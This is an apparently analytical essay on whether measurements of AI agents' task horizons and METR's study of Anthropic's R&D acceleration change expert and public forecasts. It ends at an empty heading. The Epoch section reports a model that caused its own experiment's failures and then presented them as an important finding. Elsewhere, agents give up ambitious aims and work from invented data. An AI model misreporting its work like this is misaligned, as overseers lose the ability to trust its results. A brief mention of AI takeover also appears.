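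Researchers use the agents heavily despite these failures. By October they were running 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, at a median cost of $2,400 at list prices. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model.

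An agent that succeeds less than half the time can still save time. If writing the instructions for a three-hour task and checking the result takes 20 minutes, an agent with a 46% chance of success saves an average of 83 minutes of work, or about an hour after subtracting those 20 minutes. The gain is smaller if mistakes are hard to find, and TechRadar reports that work that looks finished often needs substantial correction.

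Anthropic has published less. Infobae reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, where "led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. People were involved in all the work Anthropic measured. METR had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

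### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee, and would hand over a task only if a model met all of them.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Nothing in the experiment would have flagged the error, so a person had to notice that the conclusion made no sense.

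A score of 65% doesn't mean the models can do 65% of the job, because they may be meeting the easy requirements and missing the hard ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result. The scores can also understate what models can do. Epoch removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt. If a test drops each task as soon as models master it, its scores will stay low even while staff hand over more and more work.

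*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported the next round in November. Again, none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Models with similar benchmark results can evidently differ a lot at work. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month while OpenAI's did not change, so it would be rash to infer a trend from either company's scores.

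### Naam's comparison

The writer Ramez Naam makes the broadest case that the forecasts are too high. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he compares the length of task that AI completes inside companies at an 80% success rate to the length benchmarks suggest. He puts the workplace figure at nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

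Naam estimated his benchmark figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. The estimates are about 8.8 hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure, and 6.2 hours, which is 41 times Google's. That makes them 5.0 and 5.4 doublings too high. He says the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high.

Naam's benchmark estimates are reasonable but a little high. If the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons holds, METR's November result implies an 80% horizon of 5.4 to 6.8 hours. That is 20 to 25 times OpenAI's figure and 36 to 45 times Google's. If the ratio were as wide as it was for Claude Opus 4.5, those multiples would fall to about 9 and 16.

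Some workplace tasks fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as when a researcher asks for something ambiguous or impossible, or a tool breaks. Naam raised OpenAI's reported figure to 16 minutes to allow for this. He made no such adjustment to Google's nine minutes, which may explain part of the difference between the two companies.

OpenAI's published success rates can be used to check the size of the adjustment. If the two bands are treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoint of each, a curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through October's 46% and 35%, gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If a tenth of all tasks were impossible for any agent, the success rates on the rest would be 51% and 39%, and the 80% horizon would rise to 26 minutes. If a fifth were impossible, it would be 44 minutes. The benchmark estimate would still be 12 times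 too high, so Naam is right that adjustments of this kind are not enough to correct it.

The choice of an 80% success rate matters more. At 50%, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours, which is still a large gap but much smaller than the 33-fold gap at 80%. The 50% comparison rests on task lengths for which OpenAI has published success rates, while the 80% figure extrapolates the same curve to far shorter tasks.

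The factor of more than 100 for *AI 2027* combines two errors. The forecast was too high even for the benchmark it used, since the scenario's central path for the end of 2026 is roughly 20 times above the level that METR's November result implies. The remaining factor of about 20 is the gap between performance on the benchmark and in the workplace, which the scenario's forecasters had warned about, as Naam acknowledges.

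### Do insiders' times explain the gap?

METR measures how long tasks take people who are new to a project, rather than those who already work on it. If OpenAI's estimates describe how long its own researchers would need, they would have to be multiplied by roughly the same factor of 5 to 18 to be comparable with METR's.

That raises OpenAI's 50% horizon from 2.2 hours to between 11 and 40 hours, a range that includes METR's 27. It raises the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to between 1.3 and 4.8 hours, which includes the low estimate of the benchmark's 80% horizon but falls short of the 5.4 to 8.8 hours that the other methods give. Familiarity could therefore explain the whole gap at 50% and much of it at 80%.

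But the ratio is very rough, and OpenAI describes a task's length only as the estimated time a human would take. An AI classifier might well base its estimates on a competent programmer with no special knowledge of OpenAI's code, which would make most of the correction unnecessary.

Even if the explanation is right, it justifies the benchmark more than it justifies using the benchmark to forecast automation. A company deciding whether to hand a job to an agent cares how the agent compares with the employee, an insider, who would otherwise do it, and the shorter horizon is the relevant one for that comparison.

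### Harder assignments and missing answer keys

As agents improve, staff may trust them with vaguer and more ambitious work, which would hold success rates down. OpenAI reports that its researchers delegate longer and more high-level tasks than they used to. Sorting tasks by length partly corrects for this, but it still puts a clear three-hour task in the same band as a vague one.

The bias can also run the other way. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what staff delegate may explain part of the improvement, since people learn what agents are good at and send them more of it. This effect could be large. If a band contained only monitoring, at 79% success, and code for serving models, at 25%, then raising monitoring's share of tasks from 50% to 70% would lift the overall success rate from 52% to 63% with no change in the agents. Those 11 points are nearly half of the rise OpenAI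 reported for two-to-four-hour tasks. Without a fixed set of tasks to compare against, nobody outside the company can tell which effect is larger.

The other familiar explanation is that real work has no answer key, and people may not agree, as Lee points out, on whether the result is good. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most direct tests of this. The researchers gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, one question per agent, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' two write-ups and rejected both.

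The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them because of poor or invented data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Their own automated reviews had raised many of the objections that the experts later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The trial covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, so it is closer to a pair of case studies than a measurement. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan are also well-known sceptics of rapid self-improvement, which they acknowledge as a possible bias. A reader objected that some of the failures, such as poor budgeting, might be due more to the scaffold than to the model.

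At the other extreme, METR reported in April 2026 that agents could already complete some coding tasks on the MirrorCode benchmark that take people weeks. This contrast fits the explanation well.

OpenAI's own table counts against clear scoring as the main explanation. If it were, agents should do best at writing code, where tests can show whether it works, and worst at communication. Their estimated success is instead 69% on communication and 25% on code for serving models. The classifier may overrate prose, which is easier to make look right. Or agents may struggle with code because of the size of the codebase around it, since the models in Kwa and colleagues' experiment also had trouble with how a whole codebase fitted together. That would support the insider explanation, the only one of the three with figures large enough to account for most of the gap.

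### Is the gap growing?

Naam's second claim, that performance on real work is falling further behind the benchmark, matters more for forecasts than the first. Naam bases it on OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If real work lagged by a constant factor, exponential growth would soon make up for it. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current pace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes on METR's tasks in February 2025, and OpenAI's agents reached roughly that level on the company's own work 20 months later.

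The published rates for March and October allow a rough check, and the result depends on how the slopes are fitted. The first two rows of the table show results with a separate slope for each month, while the last two use one slope for both, the version that did better on METR's data.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, separate slopes | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
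| 80% horizon, separate slopes | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, shared slope | 37 min | 2 h 30 min | 3.5 months |
| 80% horizon, shared slope | 7 min | 28 min | 3.5 months |

With a shared slope, OpenAI's agents improved at almost exactly the 3.6-month pace that Kinniment and colleagues report for the benchmark. With separate slopes, the 50% horizon grew somewhat more slowly than on the benchmark, and the 80% horizon barely changed. Since Naam bases his claim on OpenAI's monthly figures at the 80% level, the separate slopes are probably more accurate for short tasks, which would mean that agents got much better at long tasks but not much more reliable at short ones.

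A constant rate of failure would produce that pattern. If one task in ten fails because of a broken tool or a muddled request, better models can't remove those failures, and the 80% horizon stalls while the 50% horizon keeps rising. The 80% horizon on METR's chart also stalled for a while, barely rising in 2025, but then went from 27 minutes to about three hours within six months. Four months of slow growth at OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that the gap will keep widening, and Google has published data for only one period, which is too little to show a trend.

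How some of the earlier forecasts should score depends on the answer. The LEAP experts forecast an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, which is probably too low for METR's tasks but would be 3.7 doublings too high for OpenAI's own research work. They also forecast 80% success on eight-hour tasks in 2030, which looks about three years late on the benchmark. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the 80% horizon on real work at OpenAI would reach eight hours in spring 2028 if it keeps up with METR's trend, in late 2028 if it doubles every five months, and in 2034 if it keeps doubling only every 19 months.

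## Whether measurement changes expert views

LEAP asked experts the same question about AI's impact on society by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026. Repeating a question is the most direct way to find out whether experts have changed their minds.

### AI's impact by 2040

The question used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by how much they change society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, Level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists gave a probability for each level, and the Forecasting Research Institute used these to calculate each person's expected level. The table shows the averages.

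| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The first two rows cover the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The superforecasters changed their answers about twice as much as the experts did, which halved the difference between the two groups.

The experts' average is near Level 8, but their forecasts are spread across several levels. In spring 2026 they gave Level 8 a 35% chance on average, Level 9 24%, Level 10 11%, and an impact no greater than that of credit cards the remaining 30%. Between the two surveys, 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one point and 11% lowered it by as much. The share of experts who thought Level 8 was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, while the superforecasters' most common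 choice moved from Level 7 to Level 8.

These changes can't be credited to measurement alone. The longest published time horizon rose several-fold between the two surveys, but panelists could also try the new models, read about the companies' revenue and hear what colleagues thought. Answering regular surveys about AI may have changed some minds too. The public's views barely changed over the same period, which would fit an effect of measurement if experts follow benchmarks more closely than the public does. But experts probably also use AI more and know more people who build it. To separate these causes, LEAP would have to show METR's results to a randomly chosen half of the panel before surveying everyone.

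### Greenblatt's revisions

Individual forecasters sometimes explain what changed their minds, which is information that an average of forecasts leaves out. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has revised his views in both directions. In August 2025 he took GPT-5's time horizon as evidence against very fast progress, and he later thought Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was unlikely to be right.

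By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. Greenblatt responded in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that he would radically shorten his timelines if this were true. He also said what it would have to mean. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without it. He thought this very unlikely. His own estimate that spring was a gain of about 1.6 times, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

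A gain in researchers' productivity speeds up AI progress by less than the same factor, because research also needs computing power for experiments. In July 2026, a researcher at METR put the gain at Anthropic at more than two times, though some colleagues disagreed. The researcher guessed that it would have to reach about 3.5 before research and development as a whole went twice as fast. If the relationship is a simple power law, that guess gives

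overall speed-up = (gain in researcher productivity)^0.55.

Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 then gives an overall speed-up of 1.3. This is at the top of the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that he expected for 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported on his blog, thezvi.

In November 2026, Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. By the same formula, a doubling corresponds to a 3.5-fold productivity gain, close to the fourfold gain he had said in April would change his mind. This is unusually good evidence that a measurement changed an expert's view, because he had described the test before seeing the result.

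The two reversals are also a good sign that he uses evidence well. A forecaster who can predict which way the next result will move their view should have moved it already, so repeated revisions in one direction are more worrying. Cotra acknowledged this problem in the title of her March 2026 retraction, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. They had benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but METR was free to state them and to say so.

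The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic calculates for its own models. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025, and it included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A year of progress at the later rate would therefore have taken 18 to 34 months at the earlier one.

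METR judges, partly from redacted evidence, that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within the team.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but calls that figure very uncertain. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Researchers told METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant. One said people found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. Luisa Rodriguez explains in an 80,000 Hours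 podcast episode that the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which is consistent with METR's attribution.

The largest reported gains are the weakest evidence. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because respondents had put little effort into them. By the formula above, a twelvefold gain would make research overall nearly four times as fast, above METR's upper figure of 3. Either the staff overestimated the gain, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did, or their experience wasn't typical of the company.

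The table compares METR's result with earlier estimates and with a lower reading of the same scores by the philosopher Toby Ord.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt's expectation for 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 |
| Anthropic, on releasing Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, on releasing Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, from index scores | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |
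| Ord, from index scores | about 1.4 |

### A one-off jump or a faster pace

Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models. Larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability, and a trend line that spans the jump looks steeper even if the pace of progress is the same before and after it. After allowing for the jump, he gets a speed-up of about 1.4.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic put its previous trend at 13.6 index points a year and placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. At 1.9 times the old rate, a year's progress is 25.8 points. Subtracting the 5.8 points as a one-off gain leaves 20, or about 1.5 times the old rate. This may subtract too much, since some of the 5.8 points could have come from faster research. The old trend may also include one-off gains from earlier models, which the calculation doesn't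 remove.

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, but this doesn't fully answer Ord, because compute can grow at a steady average rate and still arrive in large steps, one of which may have fallen in the later period. A better reply is that the unreleased models finished after Mythos also had high scores. If Mythos had been a one-off, later models should have improved at the old pace. METR also repeated the analysis with different benchmarks and statistical methods, and without certain models, and nearly every version gave a speed-up of about a factor of two.

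The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies instead that METR did not rely mainly on the index scores, which were just the part of the evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says the redacted evidence made it take a doubling more seriously. That is a reason to give the doubling more weight, but outsiders can't judge how much more.

Ord's 1.4 lies outside METR's 95% interval but inside its wider range of 1.3 to 3. The wider range is better to use because the 95% interval covers uncertainty about the size of a change in slope but not the possibility that the change was partly a jump.

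### Growth in other inputs

Economists would usually look for an explanation in a company's research inputs. If Anthropic's staff, data and computing power had all grown faster, its models could improve faster without any contribution from AI. METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising because, with diminishing returns, it would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input.

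METR publicly rules out only one input, faster growth in training compute. Rodriguez says that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR had figures for staff numbers, but so much is redacted that readers can't work out how much of the acceleration staff numbers account for. The explanation also partly overlaps with METR's own, because Anthropic is spending money on AI agents that do research work, and those agents are an input too. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the growth came from AI labour.

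New training methods are another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. This explanation would not require AI to do any research. But developers began releasing reasoning models in late 2024, so their arrival fits the acceleration of that period better than it fits a further doubling of pace a year later.

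Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones, and METR accepts that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic had tuned its models less closely to the benchmarks than its rivals had. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

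The index could also understate the change. METR notes that AI's improvement on mathematics benchmarks has not sped up much, even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

### Who changed their minds

Greenblatt said the study made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within the next year, and thinks AI would probably take over if they did.

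The AI Futures Project made the largest dated revision. Eli Lifland's median for a "superhuman AI researcher", able to take over AI research, moved from about 2030 to 2027. All the project's forecasters now expect one in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They named METR's study as the biggest single reason. Daniel Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that occurred, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

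The project had made the opposite judgement less than a year earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave later dates than before, largely because the forecasters had come to expect less help from AI before coding was fully automated. METR's study was about that kind of help, which helps explain its large effect on their dates.

Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly. Reports from Anthropic and OpenAI had already led him to expect something like a doubling, and he thinks people who made large revisions should have made them months earlier. He still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under half, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation.

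Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

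Ramez Naam urged forecasters to revise their views in the opposite direction that month, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. His records of real work left out Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures. He and the AI Futures Project therefore examined different companies and different kinds of evidence, so both could be right about what they measured.

This is a small and self-selected group. People who change their minds have more reason to write about it than people who don't, and many in this group already took the risk of very fast progress seriously. LEAP's second survey came six months before METR published its study, so it can't show whether a broader panel of experts would have reacted the same way.

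### Did they move too far?

Lifland's revision is much larger than a doubling of pace alone would produce. In November 2026, his old median of about 2030 was 38 to 50 months away. Doubling the pace would halve that wait and move the date to the second half of 2028. For the date to fall by the end of 2027, progress would have to average about three to four times the pace he had assumed. The new date therefore depends on further acceleration as AI takes on more of the research.

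METR's evidence for further acceleration is weaker than its evidence for the doubling. It found no major bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms that was likely to stop progress from speeding up in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it says it isn't confident in the result. Anthropic redacted that analysis too. The direction of Lifland's shift is well supported, but moving the median all the way to 2027 requires a good deal of trust in analysis that outsiders can't examine.

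Whether Greenblatt was right to say he was wrong also depends on which estimate is correct. If he was forecasting only AI's contribution, his forecast should be compared with 80% of the acceleration. A total speed-up of 2 would then mean about 1.8 from AI, well above his range. Ord's 1.4 would mean about 1.3, the top of his range, and METR's low figure of 1.3 would mean about 1.2, in the middle. His forecast was probably too low, but it was "seriously wrong" only if METR's central estimate is roughly correct.

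How far someone should move also depends on how firmly they held their earlier view. A person who had expected 1.25, and was as unsure beforehand as METR was afterwards, would settle at about 1.6, roughly halfway between their forecast and METR's figure of two. There is a case for moving further, because METR's staff had not expected much acceleration either. Their figure already reflects some of that scepticism, so averaging it with a sceptical forecast would count the scepticism twice.

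### The effect of a precise number

Many readers took METR's first time horizon chart, published in March 2025, as confirmation that AI would replace most workers within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that the study offered little evidence about that and, if anything, counted against the most aggressive forecasts. Narrower error bars would not have prevented the mistake, because readers misunderstood what the chart measures.

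The experts who revised their views in November 2026 had less excuse for overlooking the uncertainty, and some reported it. Lifland quoted the range of 1.3 to 3 when he announced his new median. But the project also calculated that, if METR is right, the acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and that single figure is easier to remember than the range behind it.

Who produced the number seems to have mattered more to experts than how large or exact it was. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7, only slightly below METR's 1.9, and it caused much less reaction. Experts had good reason to trust METR more than a company preparing to sell its shares, because METR is funded by donations, doesn't accept payment from AI companies, and had a team that had been doubtful. But METR also added new internal models and its finding on bottlenecks, so its independence can't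 be the whole explanation.

The difference between 1.9 and 2 mattered for one decision. Anthropic had promised stronger security and closer internal monitoring by the time AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up was less than a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers and said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The benchmark scores give an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so they can't show whether the true value is above or below 2. Anthropic has since said in a share-sale filing that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

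## Whether measurement changes public views and alarm

METR's figures led some experts to bring their forecast dates forward by years, but the public's average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 hardly changed between LEAP's two surveys. In surveys, the public already worries about AI more than experts do, while expecting less of the technology. That doesn't fit well with one explanation for the unchanged forecast, which is that most people underestimate AI and would be alarmed if they saw better figures.

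### Lower expectations, more worry

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares what US adults and AI experts surveyed in 2024 expected over the next 20 years.

| Over the next 20 years | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 17% | 74% |
| AI will have a positive impact on the US | 17% | 56% |
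| AI will have a negative impact on the US | 35% | 15% |
| AI will cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |

Few adults expected AI to make people more productive, but most expected it to cost jobs. Both expectations could be right if AI replaces workers instead of helping them. But people may also be answering from a general feeling that AI is bad. For truck drivers, though, experts were more likely than the public to expect job losses (62% compared with 33%).

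In a German survey reported in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) questioned 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from a list of 71, for how likely they were within ten years, how risky, how useful and how desirable. On a scale from −100 to +100, the public rated likelihood at 12.7 on average, and the experts rated it at 25.2. The public rated personal risk at 34.7 on average, and the experts rated it at 19.3.

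The public's low expectations were mainly about useful developments. Compared with the experts, the public rated AI as less likely to improve people's health but more likely to destroy humanity or escape human control.

Among the German public, people who expected more of AI were only slightly more worried about it, which is weak evidence that low expectations were keeping people calm. The correlation between expected likelihood and perceived risk was 0.21. The correlation with overall approval was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. If the correlation with risk were entirely causal, raising the public's expectations to the experts' level would add only about 2 points to its average risk rating of 34.7. The true effect may be smaller, because people who already find AI threatening may expect more of it for that reason.

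These data are also old. Petrova (2026) notes in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that the researchers collected them in early 2023, during a surge of news about chatbots. A correlation between people also can't show how the same people would respond to new evidence, which would take an experiment.

### Telling people that AI will arrive soon

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the experiment closest to the question. They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to one of three groups that read that experts expected "transformative AI" to cause widespread job losses, each with a different date: 2026, 2030 or 2060 (UC Merced, *Future Shock or Future Shrug*, 2025).

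Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, said how worried they were, and rated policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation. Shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs or more supportive of any of the policies. Reading any of the three versions modestly raised concern about unemployment but did not change policy preferences.

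UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 version raised worry by a statistically significant amount on its own. The researchers suggest that people may have found the distant date more believable. That is plausible, but a significant result for one date and not for another doesn't show that the two dates had different effects.

With about 610 people in each group, the study would usually have detected a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two dates, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of worry to the 56th. Its null results are therefore evidence against differences of that size or larger, but it could easily have missed smaller ones.

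Menon and Zhang did their fieldwork in March 2024, a year before METR published its chart. Their participants read a prediction, which is easy to dismiss as speculation. Those who doubted the 2026 date were right, since AI has not caused widespread job losses. A measurement of what AI has already done might be harder to dismiss.

### Arguments and public events

Direct arguments that AI is dangerous have had small and confusing effects. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts asked Americans how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or severe loss of power, showed each person one of eleven short arguments, and asked again. In the main poll of about 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose about 1.3 percentage points from 24%. If the changes had been random, a split at least as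 uneven as 20 to 15 would happen about six or seven times in a hundred.

One of the eleven arguments was a control, a passage about AI's contribution to music production that the researchers presented as an argument for danger. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. In an earlier round, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them, and 12 didn't change them. AI Impacts calls the polls small and scrappy. Given the control result, some of the changes in estimates in this kind of study may have nothing to do with what people read.

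The argument from expert opinion, that experts give human extinction a substantial probability such as 5%, did worst. A reader suggested that this number lowered people's estimates, because many had started with a higher one. A capability figure could have the same effect. Someone who thinks AI can already do a month's work alone would find METR's figure of 27 hours reassuring.

A longer event had a larger effect, though on a very unusual audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked its own questions.

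Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same. The average rose by 12 percentage points among those who had previously heard a little about the subject and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. It fell by 4 points among the ten self-described experts, but only two of them changed their estimates.

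The study had no control group, and one of its two authors was the speaker. People who have just heard an hour-long talk about the end of humanity may also feel they should report more concern. The audience was far from typical. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that supplied the question, the average answer was 16.2%. The event does show that newcomers' views can change a good deal when someone spends an hour making the case, much longer than most people would spend looking at a chart.

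### The missing experiment

No published randomized study appears to have shown people a measured time horizon and then asked what they expected of AI or how worried they were. A randomized trial registered by Fossett (2026), in *Anticipating AI*, may be similar. It concerns people's beliefs about technological progress and their decisions about what to learn, but the researchers are keeping the treatment secret until the trial's scheduled end in September 2026 and have not yet reported results.

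Two other experiments are relevant but don't settle the question. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI has not become a polarizing political issue. They asked about knowledge of AI and automation and beliefs about its economic effects. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) is closer to what METR measures. In its first experiment, participants read about an imaginary assistant that either could or could not act autonomously, then said how threatened they felt and whether they would support bans on advanced AI. Because that design only compares autonomy with no autonomy, it can't show whether people would react differently to 27 hours than to four.

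A simple experiment, not yet run, could test whether METR's chart changes public views and alarm. One group would see the chart, a second would see it with METR's explanations of what it measures, and a third would see neither. All three would forecast AI's progress and rate their worry, and ideally do so again a month later. Comparing the first two groups would also show how much of any alarm came from misunderstanding the chart.

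### How the chart became famous

The chart quickly spread beyond the paper's readers as screenshots circulated on X among researchers, engineers and business people. Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer quoted by Witkin, wrote in 2025 that the chart was many people's first introduction to the argument that AI would be a big deal.

Reactions intensified in February 2026, when METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. A Sky News report, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), said the result had turned the mood from feverish to panicked. One METR researcher posted a note to his old college friends saying the world was going to become "totally insane and chaotic". His colleague Joel Becker said he had stopped paying into a pension. But he also said the staff were "increasingly nervous about the measurements" they were publishing, because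 the range of possible values was so wide.

Two weeks later METR corrected the Opus 4.6 estimate from about 14.5 hours to 12. On 17 March the journalist Derek Thompson still cited the figure announced in February, more than 14 hours, when he described the chart (Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*). The correction is small compared with the interval of 5 to 66 hours, but his article shows how writers can keep citing a striking first figure after it has been revised.

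In April, Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* called the chart an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, in an article that The Indian Express reprinted. He thought it might be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart was holding up the global stock market. METR's researchers gave him estimates ranging from less than 1% to around 10% for the chance that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better versions of itself, would start that year.

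Mythos Preview set off another round of public reaction in May. METR estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026). The newsletter fasterplease, in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, described a weekend of excitement on X, where some people asked whether AI was "taking off". The article said a record alone was unlikely to persuade large companies to hand work over to AI.

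People also tended to interpret METR's work as support for what they already believed. Roose reports that technology optimists used the chart to argue that artificial general intelligence was close, while people worried about safety used it to argue that a catastrophe was close. When METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, sceptics took the result as proof that AI coding was mostly hype.

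### Three misreadings

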